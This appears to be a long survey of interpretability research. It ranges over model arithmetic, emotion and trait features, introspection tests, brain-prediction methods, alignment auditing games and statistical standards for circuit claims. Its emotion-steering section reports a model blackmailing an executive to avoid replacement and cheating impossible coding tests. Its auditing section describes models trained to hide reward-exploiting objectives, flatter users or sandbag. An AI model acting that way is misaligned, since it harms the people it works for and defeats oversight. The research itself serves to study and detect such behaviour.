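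It is less certain that the models add by rotating the helix. Kantamneni and Tegmark infer this mainly from finding a helix for the answer just before the model gives it, which shows the answer's form, but a different calculation might have produced it. They traced individual components only in GPT-J, where a few attention heads bring the two numbers together and later layers combine them. They call adding by rotation the clock algorithm, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues doubt that small networks trained on modular addition use it. The helix also did worse than a generic summary of the activations on some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, so the models may represent numbers in other ways too.

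Claude's two paths and the helix may be partly different descriptions of the same thing. A feature for numbers ending in 6 could correspond to one position on the circle with 10 steps, and a feature for numbers near 60 to a stretch of the circle with 100 steps. Either way, the human training data influenced the representation, because circles with 10 and 100 steps suit people's habit of writing numbers in base ten. But the models did not learn the carrying procedure that people teach their children.

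### Traits that people and the Assistant share

The evidence for character traits is more favourable to the human-data claim. Much of it comes from sparse autoencoders, which are networks that learn to express a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a long list. Marks and colleagues describe 2024 work in which Templeton and colleagues found features for sycophancy, secrecy and sarcasm, each strongly active on text in which people displayed that trait. When the researchers added one of these features to the model's activations, the Assistant began to display the trait too.

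Training that changes a model's character seems to involve similar features. In 2025, Wang and colleagues studied versions of GPT-4o that became broadly misaligned after training on a narrow task. The feature that controlled the misalignment most strongly was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Strengthening it made the model behave worse, and suppressing it had the opposite effect. Lu and colleagues found a direction in several models' activations that separates the Assistant from other characters. This direction exists before post-training, when it seems to represent helpful, professional people.

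In these experiments, the same internal state responds to a trait in other people's writing and produces that trait in the Assistant's. This is what we would expect from the persona selection model. But some of the features involved don't represent people. Templeton and colleagues found that features for chatbots such as Amazon's Alexa and for computer-controlled video game characters are often active when the model speaks as the Assistant.

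Marks and colleagues also warn that this evidence may be biased. Features a model learned from human text may be easier to recognise than features it acquired later, so researchers may overestimate how much of the model's behaviour depends on human traits.

### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The most detailed study of this kind is *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, without using the word itself. They averaged the model's activations over the stories for each emotion and subtracted the average over all the emotions. They then removed patterns that also occur in neutral text, which left one vector for each emotion.

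The vectors respond to meaning rather than to emotional words. In one test, a user wrote that they felt great and had just taken either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol, a painkiller that is dangerous in large doses. The "terrified" vector was more active for the larger dose, although the messages differed by only one digit and the user sounded happy in both.

Sofroniew and colleagues then tested whether the vectors affect what the model prefers. They had it choose between two activities at a time and gave each activity an Elo rating, the kind of score used to rank chess players. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if the model had chosen an activity over some alternative half the time, it would choose it about 77% of the time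 with "blissful" added and 15% with "hostile" added.

The vectors also affected much more serious choices. In one scenario, the model plays an AI system at a company and learns from emails that it will soon be replaced and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. The researchers used an early version of Sonnet 4.5 because the final version recognised the test too often to attempt blackmail. They added or subtracted vectors at 5% of the typical size of the model's activations.

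| Intervention | Runs with blackmail |
| --- | --- |
| None | 22% |
| Add "desperate" | 72% |
| Subtract "desperate" | 0% |
| Add "calm" | 0% |
| Subtract "calm" | 66% |

Adding a little anger made the model blackmail more often, but adding a lot made it blackmail less often, because it exposed the affair to the whole company and then had nothing left to threaten with. Adding either "happy" or "sad" also reduced blackmail, so an emotion's effect doesn't depend simply on whether it is pleasant.

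In another experiment, the model had to write programs to pass tests that were impossible to pass without cheating. One task was to add up a list of numbers faster than Python's built-in function can. The test lists happened to contain evenly spaced numbers, so the model could pass by using a formula like n(n+1)/2, which would give wrong answers for most other lists. It cheated in 30% of runs without intervention and in 100% after the researchers added the "desperate" vector. The steered model's text showed no clear signs of desperation, so someone reading only its outputs wouldn't have known that the vector was responsible.

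### Sharing a role without sharing an algorithm

The "desperate" vector has some of the causes and effects that the functional version of the human-data claim requires. During a normal attempt at the list task, it became more active as the model's solutions kept failing, and less active once a cheating solution passed. The interventions show that the vector also makes cheating more likely, as desperation may in people. The evidence about effects is stronger than the evidence about causes, because the researchers set the vector themselves to test its effects but only observed what preceded changes in its activity.

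Two things can play the same role but work differently. One smoke alarm detects smoke by its effect on a beam of light, and another by its effect on a small electric current. In both, smoke causes an internal state that sets off the alarm, but the steps in between differ. The blackmail experiment links a state to a choice but provides very little evidence about the steps between them. Human desperation also involves hormones and a faster heartbeat, which a language model doesn't have.

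Emotion vectors also differ from human emotions in some respects in the role they play. They mostly track whatever emotion is relevant to the next few words, whereas a person who receives terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a lasting representation of a character's mood and didn't find a convincing one. A classifier identified a hidden emotion in 76% of their test dialogues, against about 7% for guessing, but on ordinary documents it responded most strongly to passages with little emotional content. A transformer may not need a lasting mood, since it can attend to the earlier text whenever the mood becomes relevant. The same vectors also represent the emotions of the user, the Assistant and fictional characters, whereas a person's own fear is normally quite different from their idea of someone else's.

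In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, Goldenberg and Gross (2026) argue that the emotion vectors found in Claude represent concepts of emotions and aren't functional emotions. In their view, emotions serve both to interpret situations and to reorganise how a person processes information. Fear, for example, narrows attention and speeds up decisions. They accept that Claude does something like interpreting situations, but they see no sign that its processing is reorganised, because it performs the same fixed series of computations whatever emotion it represents. They also point out that brain scans don't show a consistent pattern for each human emotion, so having one consistent vector per emotion makes Claude look less like a person.

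The argument from fixed computations is weaker than it looks, because a transformer's attention depends on its activations. An emotion vector could therefore change which earlier words affect the next one without changing the number of steps. Sofroniew and colleagues didn't measure whether this happens, but they found that the vectors change what the model prefers. That is hard to reconcile with Goldenberg and Gross's claim that the vectors don't shift the model's motivational state. But a vector that changed a model's choices without affecting its attention or persistence would still lack many of the effects fear has in people.

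*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) raises a different objection, that steering can't distinguish a system with emotions of its own from one that has learned how emotional people write. Human text contains detailed information about how fear, anger and joy are related, and a model that uses these concepts to predict text will write differently when someone strengthens one of them. The essay suggests looking for states that track the system's own history and circumstances in ways that human emotion concepts don't fully explain.

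Sofroniew and colleagues report that the "desperate" vector became active during a long programming session, when Claude noted that it had used 501,000 tokens and still had work to do. No human writer has a token budget, but people run out of time and money, so the model could have extended a human concept to its own situation. The response is sensible, but it doesn't settle whether the emotion is the model's own.

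Results from other models also suggest that steering is a fairly easy test to pass. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) found that emotion vectors change the behaviour of models with as few as 124 million parameters. Steering can also push a model into states that it would never reach by itself. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), three people who didn't know which texts had been steered agreed that the joy and anger directions changed the tone as intended. But steering towards anger produced mostly garbled profanity, which is not how angry people usually write.

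### Inserting a concept and asking about it

Claude's mistaken account of its own arithmetic raises the question of whether models can report their internal states accurately. This is hard to test in ordinary conversation, because a model can imitate the way people talk about their thoughts. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) avoided this problem by putting a known state into the model. To get a vector for "bread", for example, Lindsey recorded the model's activations when it was asked to talk about bread and subtracted the average activations for other words. He then told the model that he might insert a thought, added the vector to its activations and asked whether it detected one.

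At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an inserted thought and named it correctly in about 20% of trials. With nothing inserted, it reported none in 100 trials. Inserting concepts didn't make the model answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions whose correct answer is "no", so a general tendency to agree can't explain the result. Random vectors worked less well than concepts, producing a report in 9 of 100 trials even when they were much larger.

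Other teams have repeated the experiment on open models. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) used 821 concepts and two of the largest open models. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) tested models that also accept images, and counted a success for Gemma only if it didn't claim to see the concept in the picture. The rates for the two largest models are the highest for any single layer and exclude incoherent answers.

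| Model | Reports an insertion | Reports and names it | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | – | about 20% | 0 of 100 |
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma-3-27B | – | 34.7% | 3 of 972 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61% | 3.3% | none |

The true false-alarm rates could be higher than the measured zeros. A model that gave false alarms 9% of the time would still have about a 6% chance of giving none in 30 trials. But the detection rates are too high for false alarms at that rate to explain.

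### Detecting a change and knowing what it is

Models are much better at detecting that a concept has been inserted into their activations than at identifying it. When Qwen3-235B named the wrong concept, it answered "apple" 74.8% of the time, whatever the researchers had inserted. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model detects that something unusual has happened, but not what. On this view, the correct answers come from the steering itself, because adding "bread" to a model's activations makes it more likely to talk about bread. When the researchers stopped adding the vector before the model began its answer, it named the right concept much less often.

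When asked stranger questions at one layer and strength, Qwen claimed to feel as though it had hands in 29% of coherent trials, and agreed that Donald Trump was inserting thoughts into a cow in 16%. It reported thoughts inserted into itself more often than this, so it did detect some insertions. But at many other layers, it was just as likely to report an insertion when asked about another model as when asked about itself. A control that uses only ordinary factual questions would have missed this tendency to say yes.

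A model that detects something unusual might not be introspecting. It could be sensitive to irregularities in general, responding to odd text as readily as to odd activations, and call what it detects an inserted thought because the prompt suggests it. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) distinguishes this from a model representing its own state as a state. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) cites evidence that models can't reliably distinguish a change to their activations from a change to their input, which favours general sensitivity as the explanation.

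Some of Lindsey's other experiments are harder to explain this way. In one, he inserted a concept while Opus 4.1 read an unrelated sentence. The model could often name the concept when he asked what it was thinking about, and copy the sentence correctly when he asked for that instead. In another, he forced the model to answer "bread" to a question where that made no sense, then asked whether it had meant to. It normally replied that it was an accident. But if he had added the "bread" vector to its activations before the forced answer, it claimed to have meant it and made up a reason. The model's report therefore depended on its earlier activations as well as the text. Lindsey acknowledges that he hasn't directly shown that the model represents its own states as such.

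This mixture of some real access and a lot of invention resembles an influential account of how people explain themselves. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often make up plausible reasons for their own behaviour. Claude's wrong explanation of its arithmetic therefore doesn't in itself make it different from people.

It isn't clear that models learn to detect inserted concepts from human text. Lindsey found that models without post-training gave many false alarms, and none named inserted concepts more often than it gave false alarms. Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found that detection is strongest when a post-trained model answers as the Assistant. Post-training might create the ability, or it might only bring out something the model had already learned from text. Training specifically for the task can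 improve detection. *Can LLMs Introspect?* describes a Qwen model that reached 95.5% detection with no false alarms after such training, but this result provides little evidence about what models learn from human text.

### Predicting brain recordings

A more direct way to compare models with people is to use a model's activations to predict brain activity. People read or listen to sentences in a scanner while researchers record the response yᵢ of some part of the brain to each sentence i. The researchers run the same sentences through a model and record its activations as a list of numbers aᵢ. They then look for weights w that minimise

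Σ (yᵢ − w·aᵢ)² + λ|w|²

The second term keeps the weights small. Without it, the regression could fit the data perfectly by chance, because a model may have thousands of activations and the experiment only a few hundred sentences. Finally, the researchers use the weights to predict responses to new sentences and calculate how well the predictions correlate with the recordings.

This method attracted a lot of attention around 2021, when researchers found that the activations of transformers trained to predict words predicted brain responses well. Some took this as a sign that the brain also works by predicting words, but a good prediction only requires that the activations contain, in linear form, something that varies with the brain's response. If a region responds more strongly to longer sentences, any model whose activations reflect sentence length will predict its response, whether or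 not the model processes sentences as people do.

Researchers can check for this by fitting a second regression to simple properties, such as a sentence's length and its position in a passage, and a third to those properties and the activations together. If the activations explain 30% of the variation in the recordings, the simple properties 24% and both together 32% (invented figures), the activations add only 8 percentage points to the simple properties. Brain scans also change slowly, so neighbouring sentences in a passage get similar recordings. If one is in the training data and the other in the test, the regression can succeed just by matching the test sentence to its passage. Holding out whole passages for the test prevents this.

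A third control is to compare models that differ in the property of interest. Centaur, for example, predicted brain activity hardly better than the Llama model it was made from, so its match with the recordings isn't evidence that training on human choices gave it human decision processes.

Where in the brain the recordings were made also limits what a match can show. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues, 2024) describes a network of brain areas that respond when people hear, read or produce sentences, but not when they do arithmetic, reason logically or think about what someone else believes. Some people with severely impaired language can still play chess and solve arithmetic problems. So even a perfect match in these language areas would be evidence about how a model processes language, not about how it reasons.

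A perfect match also would not show that the model and the brain use the same steps. The loop and the formula for adding the numbers from 1 to n end with the same total, so a regression could predict one program's final state from the other's without error. Recordings from earlier in the calculation would be more informative, because the programs have different intermediate values. For the same reason, comparing models with brains at several stages of processing gives better evidence, but each comparison still needs the controls for simpler properties.

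The table lists the version of the human-data claim that the evidence supports for each function.

| Function | Main evidence | What it supports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic | Traced features and helices; changing them changes the answer | Functional version for intermediate results; strong evidence against the school algorithm when the model answers in one go |
| Character traits | Features active on people's writing produce the same traits in the Assistant | Functional version, fairly strongly; nothing about the algorithm |
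| Emotions | Adding vectors changes preferences, blackmail and cheating | Functional version in part, since no lasting mood has been found; nothing about the algorithm |
| Introspection | Models report some inserted concepts, with few false alarms, but often name the wrong one | Functional version weakly; post-training may be the source |
| Language processing | Activations predict recordings from the brain's language areas | Some shared information; little about shared roles or steps |

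## What each kind of access adds, tested on systems whose mechanism is known

A study can get a language model's mechanism wrong without anyone noticing, because nobody knows the right answer. Researchers can check their methods on systems that someone designed, on models with something planted in them, or on networks small enough to test exhaustively. Several popular methods have done badly in such tests, including some that use full internal access.

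### A robot steered by living neurons

In *On the precarious path of reverse neuro-engineering* (2009), Marom, Meir and colleagues connected a Lego robot to a dish of living cortical neurons. The robot had two ultrasonic sensors, and their readings stimulated the neurons at two sites. A program recorded the order in which eight of the neurons first fired, used this to determine which side the nearest obstacle was on, and steered the robot away from it. The robot drove for 25 minutes and avoided the obstacles.

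The team then imagined a physiologist who suspects that the neurons signal an obstacle's side through the total number of spikes they fire. They tested this idea by counting all the spikes in 5-millisecond steps, ignoring which neuron had fired. A classifier trained on 80% of these counts identified the side correctly for about 90% of the rest. The steering program never uses spike counts, but the physiologist would probably conclude from this result that the robot steers by them.

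The counts contain information about the obstacle, just as a transformer's activations may contain a belief that the transformer doesn't use. Recording more spikes wouldn't correct the physiologist's mistake, but an intervention could. Suppose the physiologist swapped the labels on some of the eight neurons before the signals reached the program. The total counts would stay the same, but the order would change. If the robot then turned the wrong way, the physiologist would know that the counts alone don't steer it.

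Marom and colleagues also suggest that evolved systems may have no single design principle, so different models may work best under different conditions. Results from the robot can't support this idea, because the robot does have a single design principle.

### A microprocessor that runs Donkey Kong

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, had even better access, and they did intervene. They applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip used in the Apple I and, in nearly identical form, in an Atari games console. They knew how its 3,510 transistors were connected and could record the activity of any transistor, or remove it, while the chip started up one of three games.

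Removing a transistor had no effect in 1,565 cases and stopped all three games in 1,560. The other 385 transistors were necessary for one or two of the games. A neuroscientist might be tempted to call one of these a "Donkey Kong transistor", but the transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding binary digits, that one game happened to need and another didn't. The other methods also found patterns that were misleading or unhelpful:

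| Method | What it suggested | What engineers know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comparing each transistor's activity with the screen | Some transistors respond to the brightness of the latest pixel | The five examined have no direct role in setting brightness |
| Using one region's past activity to predict another's | In one game, the accumulator, which holds results, doesn't affect the other registers | It does affect them |
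| Reducing all the activity to six patterns | Some patterns follow the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | This is correct but explains little about how the chip computes |

Brains differ from chips in many ways, and Jonas and Kording warn against generalising too freely. But most of the differences should make the chip easier to understand, since it has only one type of transistor and behaves the same way every time.

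The choice of behaviour was part of the problem, because starting a game uses many operations at once. Jonas and Kording suggest that removing transistors would have revealed more if the chip had repeated a single operation. They also think the right hypothesis would have been fairly easy to test. Someone who suspected that a register held one of two numbers being added could change it from 5 to 7 and check whether the sum rose by 2. Internal access makes this test possible, but the investigator still has to think of it.

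### Guessing an architecture from its activations

Neuroscientists often rank artificial networks by how well their activations predict brain recordings. Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, found that networks with very different designs got nearly the same scores on recordings from monkeys' visual areas. Outside the first visual area, the scores had a standard deviation below 0.03. The networks might be equally good models of the brain, or the scoring method might be too coarse to distinguish them.

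To find out, they replaced the monkey with an artificial network whose design they knew. Each of six image-recognition designs took a turn as the target, and all six were compared on how well they predicted its activations. The conditions were ideal, because the recordings had no noise and the right design was always one of the candidates. In most cases the matching candidate differed from the target only in its random seed.

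Linear regression, the method behind most such rankings, ranked the right design first for most of the target's layers but the wrong one for several. For example, CORnet-S, which has feedback connections, best predicted some layers of ResNet18, which has none. A neuroscientist who trusted that ranking would have wrongly inferred that the target had feedback connections.

A second score, centred kernel alignment, compares whole layers. If each layer has a single unit, it equals the squared correlation between the two units' activity. The right design scored highest every time, though some wrong designs came close. For both scores, the gap between the right design and the others also depended on which images the networks saw. A real brain's design won't be among the candidates, so the highest-scoring candidate will at best be the least wrong of them.

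Knowing part of a circuit's structure can help recover its mechanism more than fitting its activity more closely. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) describes a simulated zebrafish with a known circuit running from its eyes to the neurons that control its movements. A search guided by a language model found models of this circuit that predicted its activity with record accuracy on ordinary test data but failed when the fish saw new kinds of stimuli. The search could recover the mechanism once it had information about the circuit's structure.

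### Looking for a planted secret

In an auditing game, researchers train a language model to have a hidden property, and auditors who don't know what it is try to find it. Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues ran such a game in 2025 with a model they had trained to exploit flaws in its reward and conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams found the objective. Four teams are too few to measure how much each kind of access contributes, and a team that has learned the answer can't play again.

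AI agents can play the same game many times from the same starting point. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and examine its internal features. The agent found the objective in 13% of runs, and often fixated on an early guess. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. The training-data search and the interpretability tools were key to finding the objective. In one run, the model's internal features led the agent to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, and the agent confirmed this by chatting with it. Anthropic had used this game to develop the agent, so the success rates may not carry over to other games.

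Sheshadri and colleagues got a different result when they tested many more models. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, such as flattering users or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. They used two methods to train each behaviour and two to make the models resist confessing, which gave 56 models. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each one and made ten guesses. The table shows how often one of the guesses was right.

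| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access needed | Success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | black-box | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue varied pieces of raw text | black-box | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages | black-box | 53.2% |
| Supplying the first words of the model's answers | black-box | 51.6% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | internal | 22.3% |

Other internal-access tools helped more than honesty steering, but none matched the best black-box tools. On the models easiest to audit, five internal tools raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models trained more strongly not to confess, they lowered it slightly.

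The agents were looking for a behaviour, so these results don't show that behaviour is the better guide to mechanism. An auditor who sees that a model praises everything Anthropic's researchers write has found the answer, even without knowing how the model recognises them. The results also depended on the agents' skill. In a model that cheated on programming tests, an interpretability tool found features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent didn't work out what they meant.

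The best black-box tools probably succeeded partly by exposing the training data. When the agent had the biased model write users' messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, as users in its training examples had. Having a model continue raw text worked best on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, with success rates of 87% and 83%. The gain was much smaller for models trained on example conversations.

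Black-box tools also depend on what a model reveals. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.79 between how often models mentioned a planted bias in their written reasoning and how often auditors with only black-box access found it. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 game by Taylor and colleagues in which black-box access wasn't enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

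### How many trials a claim needs

Success rates in auditing games describe particular tools and auditors. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) ask how much evidence any method would need to establish a claim about a mechanism. They measure this by the claim's information distance, D\*, which is the average information a trial gives for distinguishing the true mechanism from the most similar one that would make the claim false.

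For example, suppose that intervening on certain components changes a network's answer as predicted 94% of the time, and we want to establish that the true rate is above 90%. The hardest alternative to rule out is a rate of exactly 90%. Each success favours 94% over 90% by a factor of 0.94/0.90, and each failure favours 90% by a factor of 0.10/0.06. The average gain per trial, using natural logarithms, is

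D\* = 0.94 ln(0.94/0.90) + 0.06 ln(0.06/0.10) = 0.04088 − 0.03065 = 0.01023

Let α be the highest acceptable probability of asserting the claim when it is false. He and colleagues proved that any method that meets this standard, and is sure to establish the claim eventually if it is true, needs on average at least

log(1/α) / D\*

trials. With α = 0.05, this is ln 20 / 0.01023, or about 293.

For a real experiment, the investigator can choose among several actions, such as different starting states. The general definition is

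D\* = max over w of [min over θ′ of Σ wₐ KL(Pₐ, P′ₐ)]

Here wₐ is the fraction of trials spent on action a, and Pₐ and P′ₐ are the probabilities of its outcomes under the true mechanism and under a mechanism θ′ that makes the claim false. KL(P, P′) is the sum of P log(P/P′) over the outcomes, as in the example. The minimum selects the alternative that is hardest to exclude, and the maximum selects the most informative mix of actions.

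The investigator doesn't need to know the true mechanism in advance. A procedure described by He and colleagues chooses its actions as it learns, and the number of trials it needs approaches the lower bound as the permitted error rate, α, gets smaller. At ordinary error levels it needs more trials than the bound. In a network where the best set of components had a 94% success rate, their method typically took about 1,280 trials to show that some set passed 90%, partly because it had to find the right set among 42. The number of trials needed also rises steeply as the best set's true rate gets closer to 90%. The lower bound would be about 1,260 trials at a true rate of 92% and about 5,230 at 91%.

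D\* is zero when a mechanism that makes the claim false produces exactly the same data as one that makes it true, as in the arguments of Block and Anderson. No amount of data is then enough, because a method that asserts the claim at most 5% of the time when it is false will also assert it at most 5% of the time when it is true.

### Two networks that one internal recording separates

He and colleagues describe two noisy networks of four units. In the recurrent network, each unit reads the other three and turns on if an odd number of them are on. The units do this correctly 78%, 80%, 83% and 85% of the time. In the other network, a chain, unit 1 is a coin flip and each later unit copies the one before it with 69.7% accuracy. The investigator sets unit 1 and reads the output two steps later, from unit 1 of the recurrent network or unit 3 of the chain.

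To see why they behave alike, write each unit's state s as −1 if it is on and 1 if it is off. Checking for an odd number of units then amounts to multiplying their states. If nothing goes wrong, the recurrent network's units 2, 3 and 4 hold s₁s₃s₄, s₁s₂s₄ and s₁s₂s₃ after one step. Unit 1 multiplies these together at the next step:

(s₁s₃s₄)(s₁s₂s₄)(s₁s₂s₃) = s₁³s₂²s₃²s₄² = s₁

Every square is 1, so the output equals the input whatever values the other units held. A unit that is right with probability p multiplies the correlation between input and output by 2p − 1. The product of these factors is 0.56 × 0.60 × 0.66 × 0.70 = 0.155 for the four units of the recurrent network and 0.394 × 0.394 = 0.155 for the two copying steps in the chain. In both networks, the output therefore matches the input 57.8% of the time.

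The networks differ in integrated information, a quantity that proponents of a contested theory identify with consciousness. It measures how much of a system's influence on its own states would be lost if the system were cut in the least damaging way. The chain has none because nothing feeds into its first unit, so cutting that unit's inputs loses nothing. The recurrent network has 0.28 bits. For experiments that only set the input and read the output two steps later, D\* is zero, and no number of trials can establish that the recurrent network has any integrated information.

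Recording unit 2 after the first step distinguishes the recurrent network from the chain, even if the recording is wrong 10% of the time. When units 3 and 4 start in the same state, the recording shows unit 2 matching unit 1 in 74% of trials for the recurrent network and 66% for the chain, so a trial provides only 0.016 units of evidence on average. When they start in different states, it shows unit 2 as the opposite of unit 1 in 74% of trials for the recurrent network but only 34% for the chain, and the average rises to 0.329 units. The average over all starting states is 0.172 units. Odds of 20 to 1 require about 3.0 units, or 17 trials. Using only starting states where units 3 and 4 differ would reduce this to about nine.

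Seventeen trials are enough only because the investigator knows that the system is one of these two. Establishing a claim about an unknown system requires ruling out every alternative. For another four-unit network, it took a median of about 39,000 observed steps to establish that integrated information was above 1.004 bits.

An investigator could also tell this particular pair apart from behaviour by reading the output after one step or three. But He and colleagues prove that every recurrent network has a feed-forward network that matches it at any chosen delay, which makes the unfolding argument exact for noisy networks.

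Partial internal access can also leave the mechanism ambiguous. In a five-unit network of the same odd-number type, recordings of three units depend on the two hidden units only through the product of their values of 2p − 1. Hidden units with values of 0.8 and 0.4 therefore cannot be distinguished from units with values of 0.64 and 0.5, however long the recording lasts, although the networks' integrated information can differ. Setting one hidden unit once is enough to distinguish them.

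### Equal accuracy with two, three or four units

He and colleagues then trained 30 recurrent networks, each with six hidden units, to read binary digits and track whether the number of 1s so far was odd. All 30 networks were right on all 64 possible six-digit sequences.

To find which units carried this information, the researchers swapped activations between inputs. Suppose a network has read 110, which has an even number of 1s. The researchers replace the activations of some of its units with those it has after reading 100, which has an odd number, and then let it read 011. If those units carry the parity of the count so far, the network should answer "odd", although the full input, 110011, has an even number of 1s. The researchers defined the circuit's size as the smallest number of units for which this worked more than 90% of the time. It was two units in ten networks, three in nineteen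 and four in one.

These differences show that perfect accuracy doesn't determine where a network stores a variable, but the algorithm may still be the same. All 30 networks may update the parity digit by digit and differ only in how many units they spread it over. Circuit size also depends on the 90% threshold. In one network, accuracy was 100% at two points in training, but the circuit shrank from four units to three between them because the best set of three units rose slightly above 90%.

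The researchers repeated this with GPT-2 small and five models of the same design trained from different seeds. The models had to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the name that appears only once. The researchers then ran each sentence with the other name repeated, and copied the outputs of chosen attention heads from that run into the original run. If those heads carried the answer, the model should switch to the other name. The table shows how often four of the models switched.

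| Model | Best pair of heads | Best three heads | Heads needed to pass 90% | Median trials to establish this number is enough |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 small | 46.6% | 90.5% | 3 | 93,916 |
| Seed 343 | 90.5% | 99.0% | 2 | 72,728 |
| Seed 49 | 90.7% | 99.2% | 2 | 43,756 |
| Seed 81 | 97.5% | 99.9% | 2 | 391 |

All six models chose the right name at least 98.9% of the time. The models trained from different seeds relied on different pairs of heads, which adds an internal comparison to the earlier seed experiments. The last column varies so much because its values depend on how far the best set is above 90%.

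Researchers often skip this kind of calculation and test a circuit on a fixed set of prompts. He and colleagues found that this can be unreliable when many sets compete. It accepted claims that were false by half a percentage point 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. Their method accepted none of these claims in 3,600 tests.

### Circuit claims in larger language models

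Larger models have too many combinations of heads to test them all. He and colleagues audited seven models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters on the names task, recalling countries' capitals, and multiple-choice questions. They first searched for promising sets of heads. Before starting the live interventions, they registered claims such as "at most three heads are enough", together with a predicted number of trials.

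The researchers established 220 of the 223 claims they tested, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions for each. The number of interventions was within the predicted range for 89% of the claims. The success rate is high partly because the researchers registered only claims that a preliminary test had suggested were true. But the claims also held up on new prompts, and the accurate predictions of how many interventions were needed are evidence that the theory works outside toy networks.

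Showing that no smaller circuit is enough takes far more work, because investigators have to rule out every smaller set. Testing every head in a model individually took about a thousand interventions, and testing every pair took between 100,000 and 300,000. The researchers showed that a model with 1.5 billion parameters needs exactly two heads to recall capitals, while models from the same family with 0.5 and 3 billion need exactly three. All three models were right at least 99.9% of the time.

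These results show which heads carry the answer at the end of the prompt, but not how the model computed it. In the summing program described at the beginning, someone could know which variable holds the running total without knowing whether the loop counts up or down. The results also apply only to the kinds of prompts tested.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

More than one circuit in a network may reproduce the same behaviour. If a network computes an answer separately in two groups of heads, either group may pass the tests by itself. He and colleagues found something similar in one partly trained recurrent network, where three different sets, each of at most three units, passed the 90% threshold.

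The same circuit can also fit more than one algorithm. Suppose an electronic gate gives a high voltage only when both its inputs are high. If high means 1, the gate computes "and". If high means 0, the output is 0 only when both inputs are 0, so the gate computes "or".

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) describes two main ways of explaining networks. Some researchers start with an algorithm and look for it in the network, while others start with a circuit and try to work out what it computes. The paper reports that Méloux and colleagues showed in 2025 that, with either approach, several algorithms can fit one circuit and several circuits can fit one algorithm.

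Asking for the smallest circuit removes some of this ambiguity. In each of the five GPT-2 models trained from different seeds, only one of the 10,296 possible pairs of heads passed 90%. But a network doesn't have to use the smallest set of components that could carry an answer, so choosing the smallest is partly a convention about what to call the circuit.

### Maps that fit any algorithm to any network

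To look for an algorithm inside a network, researchers need a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under mild conditions, any algorithm fits any network perfectly if the map can be arbitrarily complicated.

Suppose a network with random weights reads two bits and has a different activation for each of the four possible inputs. A map from activations to an algorithm's variables could list the four activations and label the one for input 1, 1 as "carry" and the others as "no carry". The network would then appear to calculate the carry in binary addition, but the map does the calculation. The map can also run in reverse. To set the carry to 1, an experimenter uses it to find an activation that makes the rest of the network give the output the algorithm requires, so interventions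 appear to confirm the explanation too.

Sutter and colleagues confirmed this in experiments, including one in which networks chose between two names. Their maps passed intervention tests almost perfectly even in untrained networks with random weights. The maps also worked on inputs they hadn't been fitted to, so testing on new data wouldn't have revealed the problem. Fitting the same kind of map to an untrained network might reveal it, because if the map does equally well there, its success on the trained network isn't evidence about what training produced.

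This result doesn't undermine the circuit claims of He and colleagues, because they swapped the outputs of whole heads and didn't fit a map. They note that their method also works for features learned from activations. For those features, enough trials can rule out chance, but not the possibility that the map, rather than the network, performs the computation.

One response is to allow only simple maps, usually linear ones. Sutter and colleagues recommend this when there is reason to believe the network stores the relevant variable linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do. That supports starting with linear maps, but researchers who look mainly for linear variables are less likely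 to find non-linear ones.

*Parasite Features* (2026) shows that linear maps can also mislead, by combining causally unrelated features into something that imitates the variable a researcher is looking for. In one example, the gender of a sentence's subject seemed to control whether the verb was singular or plural. The most restricted maps, which only rotate the activations, failed on harder tasks and so can miss real variables, while more flexible maps were more likely to find spurious ones. Researchers therefore need further checks whichever kind they use.

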